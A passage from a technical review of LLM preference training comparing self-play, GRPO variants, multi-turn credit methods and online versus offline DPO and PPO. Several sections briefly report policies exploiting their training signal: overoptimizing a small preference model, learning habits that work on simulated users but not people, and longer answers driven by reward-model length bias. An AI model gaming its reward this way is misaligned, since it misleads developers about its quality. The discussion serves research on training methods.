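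Later work has focused on fixing problems with self-play. *RSPO* (2025) warns that SPPO can drift far from the reference model and overoptimize its preference model, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. A preference model can therefore be exploited much as a reward model can, and *RSPO* adds a penalty to prevent both problems. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's preference margins are poorly calibrated and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

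None of these comparisons changes only the Bradley–Terry assumption while keeping the labels, starting model and amount of fresh data the same. For most chat training, I would start with a regularly updated reward model and try Nash learning only if the preference data contain clear cycles.

### When GRPO turns answers into rivals

Some rewards, such as win rates and bonuses for variety, depend on the other answers in a group. The group-mean baseline is safe only if an answer can't affect the other answers' rewards. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when it can.

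On average, GRPO and RLOO credit an answer with its own reward minus the mean reward of the other answers in its group. An answer that raises the others' rewards therefore loses credit, although the correct gradient of the group's total reward would give it credit for the increase.

Suppose a developer rewards quality multiplied by $(1 + 2d)$, where $d$ is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers of quality 0.8 each earn 2.4, while two identical answers of that quality each earn 0.8. GRPO subtracts the pair's mean reward from each answer's reward, which gives zero advantage in both cases, so it can't learn to prefer the varied pair.

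For a bonus based on differences between pairs of answers, GRPO keeps only a fraction

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of the correct weight, where $K$ is the group size. That is zero for two answers, a third for four and three sevenths for eight. Even an enormous group would keep only half.

The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group:

$$A_k = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal{G} \setminus \{y_k\}).$$

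Here $R(\mathcal{G})$ is the group's total reward, and the second term is that total recomputed without answer $k$. For rewards built from pairwise distances, this requires no extra model calls. Groups of two need a different baseline, because removing one answer leaves no pair to compare.

Gao and colleagues tested the correction on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, using two tasks. One was to reproduce the spread of survey answers in different countries, with a reward computed from the real survey results. The other was open-ended writing, where the reward was a reward model's score multiplied by a bonus for variety.

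| | Untrained | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey error, groups of 2 (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Survey error, groups of 8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Distinct answers in 10 samples, groups of 2 | 4.33 | 2.65 | 4.56 |
| Distinct answers in 10 samples, groups of 8 | 4.33 | 3.51 | 4.55 |

In the survey task, GRPO with groups of two nearly always gave the majority answer. REINFORCE without a group baseline did better, with an error of 0.13.

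In the writing task, greater variety came with a lower score for the first answer. With groups of two, the first answer scored 9.04 after GRPO and 8.51 after Team-GRPO. A developer whose users see only one reply may prefer the GRPO model.

A simpler repair works when the variety bonus is added to quality and treats both answers in a pair alike. Multiplying the bonus by $2(K-1)/(K-2)$ then restores the right balance for groups of three or more. No such multiplier fixes the reward used in the writing task, which multiplies quality by variety.

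### Tournaments as a reward

The correction would be a mistake for a reward based only on win rates. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group's total reward is constant, its correct gradient is zero, and Team-GRPO would learn nothing. GRPO without division by the spread gives each answer its win rate minus ½, which is the correct signal for self-play. Gao and colleagues describe this case as harmless on its own. But if the reward combines win rates with a variety bonus, GRPO would slightly strengthen the competition and weaken the bonus.

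*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses competition between reports to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports using web search. For each question, the model in training writes eight reports. A larger Qwen model compares them in pairs using a rubric, and each winner earns a point and advances to the next round. After several tournaments with reshuffled pairings, the software rescales the points to a 0–1 scale, adds a reward for correct formatting, and passes the total to GRPO.

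A knockout tournament among eight reports takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. Repeating the tournament matters because a strong report can lose to the best one in the first round and finish with no wins, but four tournaments take as many comparisons as comparing every pair.

| Score on Deep Research Bench | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores with GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
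| Rubric scores with GDPO, a GRPO variant | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Ten tournament settings, range | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 |

The headline gain of 4.5 points compares the best of the ten tournament settings with the all-pairs method. The ten settings averaged 51.8 at the end, only about a point above the best baseline, and four of them scored below it. More tournaments didn't reliably help. The same model served as judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect its biases.

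These results support comparing answers directly more than they support tournaments. Reflection also found with Beam that pairwise verdicts gave a more useful reward than separate scores. However, when all eight reports are correctly formatted, GRPO cancels the tournament's rescaling by dividing by the spread of the rewards, so nearly identical reports can still get full-sized advantages.

### Credit between turns

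Suppose a user asks for a week's travel plan without mentioning a budget. A complete plan looks helpful and may score well, but two turns later the user rejects it as too expensive. Asking about the budget first scores worse when the reply is judged alone, but it leads to a better conversation.

The value of a reply $y_h$ at turn $h$ is the expected score of the finished conversation,

$$Q(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid s_h, y_h\big],$$

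where $s_h$ is the conversation so far. If asking leads to an average score of 0.8 and guessing to 0.5, and the policy does each half the time, their advantages are +0.15 and −0.15. As with the tokens of a single answer, a critic or sampled continuations can estimate these values.

Logged dialogues contain real users, but those users responded to a different model. If the new policy asks a question the old model didn't, the next logged message probably won't contain an answer. Reweighting the logs becomes impractical after a few turns because the importance ratios multiply across turns. A simulated user, usually another language model given a persona and a goal, can respond to anything, but the policy then learns what works on the simulator. Logs are still useful as realistic starting points for simulated conversations.

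### Three ways to train on conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) extended Nash learning to whole conversations. Its method, MTPO, compares two finished dialogues and uses a value function to carry the resulting preference back to earlier turns. MTPO outperformed RLHF baselines in a simulation where one model teaches another a random topic. In a second environment with a known reward, MTPO was trained only on preferences but matched reinforcement learning on that reward.

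MTPO's latest policy also converges to the equilibrium, but Munos and colleagues note that the speed of convergence depends on the inverse of the reference model's smallest nonzero probability. That factor is very large for a language model, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), needs no separate critic. It picks a turn, samples two replies from the same history, and continues both conversations with a simulated user. If their final scores are $R$ and $R'$, it minimizes

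$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s_h)} - \eta\,(R - R')\right)^2.$$

Only the two replies at the chosen turn receive credit. Differences later in the conversations add noise that averages out over many pairs. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulated user, beat versions trained with DPO and, in long conversations, the 70-billion-parameter model.

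CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each candidate reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. Its reward combines task success, a judge's rating of the interaction and a penalty for length. The team tested the trained models on document writing, coding and mathematics. In simulated conversations, task performance was on average 18.5% higher than the baselines', and ratings of interactivity were 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. Because it includes a human study, CollabLLM provides the strongest evidence of the three that training on simulated users can help real ones.

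### How far to trust a simulated user

Chat models are unrealistic when they play users because their training rewards clear and cooperative writing. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants were worse at imitating users. They trained a separate model on real users' messages. In coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was 57.4% when this model played the user and 74.6% when a prompted assistant did. A policy trained only with prompted assistants as users may never learn to handle vague or incomplete requests.

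The policy can also learn habits that work better with simulated users than with people. For example, it may ask too many questions, because a simulated user keeps answering unless its designer gives it a reason to stop. Beam did this after training on tasks that required questions. Penalizing each extra turn helps, as does including prompts that the policy should answer immediately.

Simulated users seem reliable enough for finding obvious failures, such as never asking for missing information, and for choosing between training recipes whose results differ widely. They are poor at estimating user satisfaction. A developer should evaluate the policy with a different simulator from the one used in training, then have people hold complete conversations with both the old and the new policy. Rating transcripts of simulated conversations is cheaper, but it can't show how a real user would have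 replied.

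## Deciding whether online training is worth its cost

Online training needs a reward model, a system for generating answers, and often several times the compute of DPO. A team that already has preference pairs could run DPO on them directly instead. Published comparisons often give a poor estimate of what the team would lose by doing so, because they change several things at once.

### What changes between DPO and PPO

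Moving from offline DPO to PPO replaces a fixed set of answers with fresh ones, adds an explicit reward model, and changes the loss function. The amount of tuning usually differs too, since PPO has more settings. Several methods in between make only some of these changes:

| | Source of the answers | Explicit reward model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | No | Pairwise |
| DPO with distilled labels | Fixed dataset | Yes | Pairwise |
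| Iterated DPO | Policy, refreshed for a few rounds | Usually | Pairwise |
| Semi-online DPO | Policy, refreshed every few updates | Yes | Pairwise |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Yes | Pairwise |
| PPO or GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Policy gradient |

In iterated DPO, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next round. Semi-online DPO repeats this cycle more often. In every row with a reward model, a checker replaces it when rewards are verifiable.

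### The same loss on fresh and fixed answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss the same and changed where the answers came from. The loss was IPO, which is related to DPO and pushes the gap between two answers' log-ratios toward a fixed target. The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges.

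At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons against a fixed baseline. It also reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, though the margin was smaller on Chatbot Arena conversations and on harmlessness. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the offline runs searched over learning rates, penalties and run lengths, while the online runs used one configuration that earlier work had tuned on summarization. But equal KL doesn't mean equal compute, and the online runs also had to generate answers and train a preference model.

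The team then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied answers | Shuffle an online run's answers and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The dataset's answers are too weak | Train offline on answers from finished online policies | Win rate stayed low |
| Policies classify pairs less accurately than preference models | Compare policies' accuracy with the quality of their answers | Accuracy was lower, but barely related to quality |
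| Pairwise losses are at fault | Imitate only the better answer in each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative because it changed only the order of the labeled answers. A little shuffling did no harm, but full shuffling removed most of the advantage. The policy therefore seems to learn most from answers it is still likely to produce. Offline training also worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy.

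One reason is that a pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers probabilities of 0.4 each and all other answers 0.2 combined. If training changes these to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89, the DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.10, although the preferred answer is a quarter as likely as before. Tang and colleagues saw the preferred answers' probabilities fall in all their runs, most sharply in the offline ones. Online training limits this by sampling the answers that gain probability.

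### How much tuning can change the winner

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO and DPO as complete methods. On dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%.

Their safety experiment shows the effect of a mismatch between the data and the policy. The starting model was trained on a general instruction dataset, and after DPO on a separate safety dataset, only 55.4% of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning the model on the safety dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Iterated DPO on the model's own answers reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

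On programming problems, where tests supplied the reward, PPO's result depended heavily on its settings. These are the shares of introductory problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within five attempts:

| | Solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, first version | 18.0% |
| with normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| with larger batches as well | 42.3% |
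| with a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

Iterated DPO beat the first version of PPO by 16 points, but not the later version. On dialogue, even the first version of PPO scored higher than both kinds of DPO on a separate reward model. Online training didn't always help, though. With a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model, the supervised model solved 30.0% of the introductory problems, compared with 29.4% for PPO and 20.9% for iterated DPO.

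Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, training both from the same 13-billion-parameter model on the same data. PPO had the higher average score across 11 benchmarks whichever dataset was used, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The overall average understates PPO's benefit for chat, where it led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

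As in the PPO runs, the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets, and the supervised model scored 56.8 without any preference training. A team using one of the weaker datasets would gain more from replacing it than from replacing DPO.

### How fresh the answers need to be

The policies in those studies are obsolete. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives a clearer test of freshness. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied $s$, the number of updates before the system that generates answers gets the latest weights. Training is fully online at $s = 1$. In the offline runs, all answers came from the starting model and were labelled with the same reward. The offline and online runs therefore differed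 in freshness, but both used an explicit reward.

The mathematics runs used a verifiable reward. The chat runs used a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, and AI judges scored the results.

| | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
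| Semi-online, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online, $s = 5$ | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. The chat runs, which used a learned reward, needed more frequent refreshes. Refreshing every 10 updates ($s = 10$) nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but achieved only about 40% of the gain from offline to online DPO on Arena-Hard, while $s = 5$ achieved almost all of it. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered all of them, so longer intervals might work with a larger prompt set.

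Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and lower on Arena-Hard, and both differences were smaller than the gap between offline and online DPO on the same benchmark. These results are consistent with the small differences among online optimizers in earlier sections, and they suggest that iterated DPO failed on code in 2024 more because of that particular setup than because of the pairwise loss.

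Semi-online DPO has two practical advantages. The system can generate all the answers for an interval in parallel without waiting for new weights, and each training step needs only two answers per prompt in memory, whereas GRPO trains on the whole group. However, Lanchantin and colleagues saw training suddenly diverge until they raised Adam's epsilon, a small constant that limits updates when gradients are close to zero.

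The chat gains came with longer answers, because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit the effect. Training only on chat prompts also lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0. Adding mathematics problems with their verifiable reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 57.3 and the Arena-Hard score to 57.1.

### What the reward model adds by itself

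Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, a study from September 2026, tested the other main difference. Their method, DP3O, trains an explicit reward model on the preference pairs but generates no new answers. The reward model instead supplies a probability $\hat p$ that the preferred answer in each existing pair really is better, and DPO trains toward the target

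$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where ordinary DPO would use 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a pair with $\hat p = 0.6$ gets a target of 0.8, so a doubtful label pulls less strongly on the policy.

The team trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on 4,700 dialogue prompts. A reward model based on Mistral 7B provided the preference labels in place of human annotators, so the team could flip a known share of them. Each win rate below is an average over comparisons with the supervised model's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers.

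| | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterated DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterated DPO. It still scored 4.7 points below iterated DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call their performance comparable. The first half of the improvement took an extra 0.63 hours, and the second half took another 1.12 hours. Stopping iterated DPO after two rounds would have reversed the ranking, because it had scored only 61.8% by then.

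Label noise also reversed the advantage of online training. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model often picked the wrong answers, and each round of iterated DPO trained the policy further in the wrong direction. The final policy lost to the supervised model more than 80% of the time. The noise also hurt offline methods, but they couldn't compound the error because they didn't generate and mislabel new answers.

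On real preference data with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, DP3O's gains over DPO were smaller. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 2.5 points higher with Mistral and 1.1 points higher with Llama 3.

### Why an explicit reward model could help at all

These results are puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it learned from, and generating answers adds no new human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalize this by proving that online RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, the policy class contains the optimum, and training finds it exactly.

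They then tested whether online training beat offline training in a setting designed to meet those conditions as closely as possible. On a summarization task, they trained Pythia policies and reward models from the same checkpoint on the same data. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt and applied DPO to the best and worst. It beat offline DPO in GPT-4o's evaluations, with the same hyperparameters and number of updates. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels.

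More data for the policy didn't explain the improvement from online training, since nearly tripling the number of prompts with extra generated answers barely changed the win rate. The reward model didn't need especially varied data either, because online training still improved the DPO policy when every training pair came from the supervised model.

Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as classifiers, and the DPO policies did worst. The ranking was the same when each model had to select the best of many new answers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference and a possible cause: a policy could memorize randomly flipped labels, while a reward model with the same underlying network stayed at chance.

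Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that judging is often easier to learn than generating. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to give the right turn in every cell. Preference data may be enough to learn the simple judge. Reinforcement learning then uses compute to find a policy that scores highly with that judge, searching only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO learns the policy directly from the preference pairs, so it has to search a much larger space.

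Reward models much smaller than the policy reportedly selected answers about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that summaries are easy to judge, but the evidence is indirect. The preference data could have limited all the reward models equally, even if judging summaries well is hard.

A better judge can't be the whole explanation either. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling test and Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs, an explicit model had labelled the answers, but training on stale answers still did worse. The information argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes exact optimization. In a real run with limited updates, fresh answers can focus training on mistakes the policy currently makes. Most plausibly, the reward model learns more from the pairs than the policy would, and fresh sampling transfers more of what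 it learned to the policy.

### The case for staying offline

For agents, each attempt can involve paid services and long waits. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OffSeeker* for a research agent that searches the web. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They trained their own 8-billion-parameter agent without an online stage, using supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 attempts and DPO on 21,000 pairs. Collecting those attempts also required live searches, but the team paid for them only once and can reuse the attempts in every later experiment.

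On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding obscure facts on Chinese websites, the offline agent scored 26.6, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, which is four times its size and had online training. But WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of the same size, scored 31.8. Within model families, online training raised a 30-billion-parameter WebSailor model from 28.3 to 44.1 but lowered the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive agent from 15.7 to 15.1. The systems used different data, so the cross-system scores are weak evidence about the training method, but they show that good demonstrations can make a small offline agent competitive with some larger online ones.

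Offline training has trouble with outputs that must follow an exact format. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker. The reward came from a map of user choices, built from about 90,000 interactions. At low $\beta$, DPO models stopped following the format because the training pairs contained no malformed outputs, so nothing penalized them. GRPO sampled such outputs, gave them the lowest reward, and kept every output valid even with no KL penalty.

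The best model was trained with GRPO, then with DPO on pairs drawn largely from the GRPO model's outputs. In a blind listening test, the 1.5-billion-parameter version matched a carefully prompted GPT-4o mini. A short online stage can therefore make a later offline stage safer, so a team can use both in the same run.

DPO's weaknesses also don't apply to every offline method. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO and similar losses can't improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is weak without making it worse where the reference is already ideal. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, and the reference model already produces A and B in a 70:30 ratio. If the ideal policy matches people's preferences in proportion, the ratio should stay at 70:30, but DPO's optimum at $\beta = 1$ is about 84:16.

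This doesn't justify training online, because ordinary RLHF with an exact Bradley–Terry reward has the same optimum. Hu and colleagues instead propose new offline losses that avoid the problem, and they report higher win rates than DPO-based methods.

### Choosing a method

The first thing to check is whether the reward model ranks the policy's own answers well. If it doesn't, online training will amplify its mistakes, and better preference data would help more. The second is how far the dataset's answers are from the policy's. A quick first test is to compare the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to each. When the preference pairs already come from the starting policy and have good labels, a single round of online DPO may only match offline DPO, as it did in an experiment by Swamy and colleagues.

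| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels or an unreliable reward model | Offline training, with the savings spent on data |
| Little compute, and pairs from the current policy | Offline DPO |
| Little compute, and a reward model that is accurate on the existing pairs | DPO with distilled labels |
| Pairs from very different models | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then DPO on the policy's own answers |
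| Open-ended chat with a reliable reward model | Semi-online DPO, refreshed about every five updates |
| Mathematics or code with a reliable checker | GRPO, or semi-online DPO with longer intervals |
| Strict output formats | A short online stage, then DPO |
| Agents with slow or expensive tools | Offline training first, then a short online trial |

Compute matters most for long answers and tool use, where generation accounts for most of the expense. For short chat answers, the engineering time needed to keep a reward model and a generation system working may matter more. A team that already runs both for other training stages, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air, needs little extra work to use them for preference training.

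### A fair pilot

A pilot can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

1. Train DPO on the existing pairs with their human labels.
2. Keep the same answers, but let the reward model label them.
3. Replace the answers with pairs from the starting policy.
4. Refresh those answers every few updates.
5. Replace the pairwise loss with RLOO or GRPO.

If most of the improvement appears at step 2 or 3, the team can stop there and avoid building an online system. If it appears at step 4, fresh answers are worth generating.

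All five versions should use the same starting checkpoint, prompts and human labels. The reward model should train only on those labels, because an off-the-shelf model trained on a much larger dataset would give steps 2 to 5 extra information. Each version should also get the same number of tuning trials, as Xu and colleagues' PPO results show. The number of updates is a poor measure of compute, so the team should record total GPU-hours, including generation, reward-model training and failed runs.

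The comparison should use each version's best checkpoint, chosen on prompts not used in the comparison, and should also report quality at similar KL divergences. People or an independent judge should compare the answers, with length taken into account. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split requires about 780 comparisons, not counting ties. Training each version with at least three seeds would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs.
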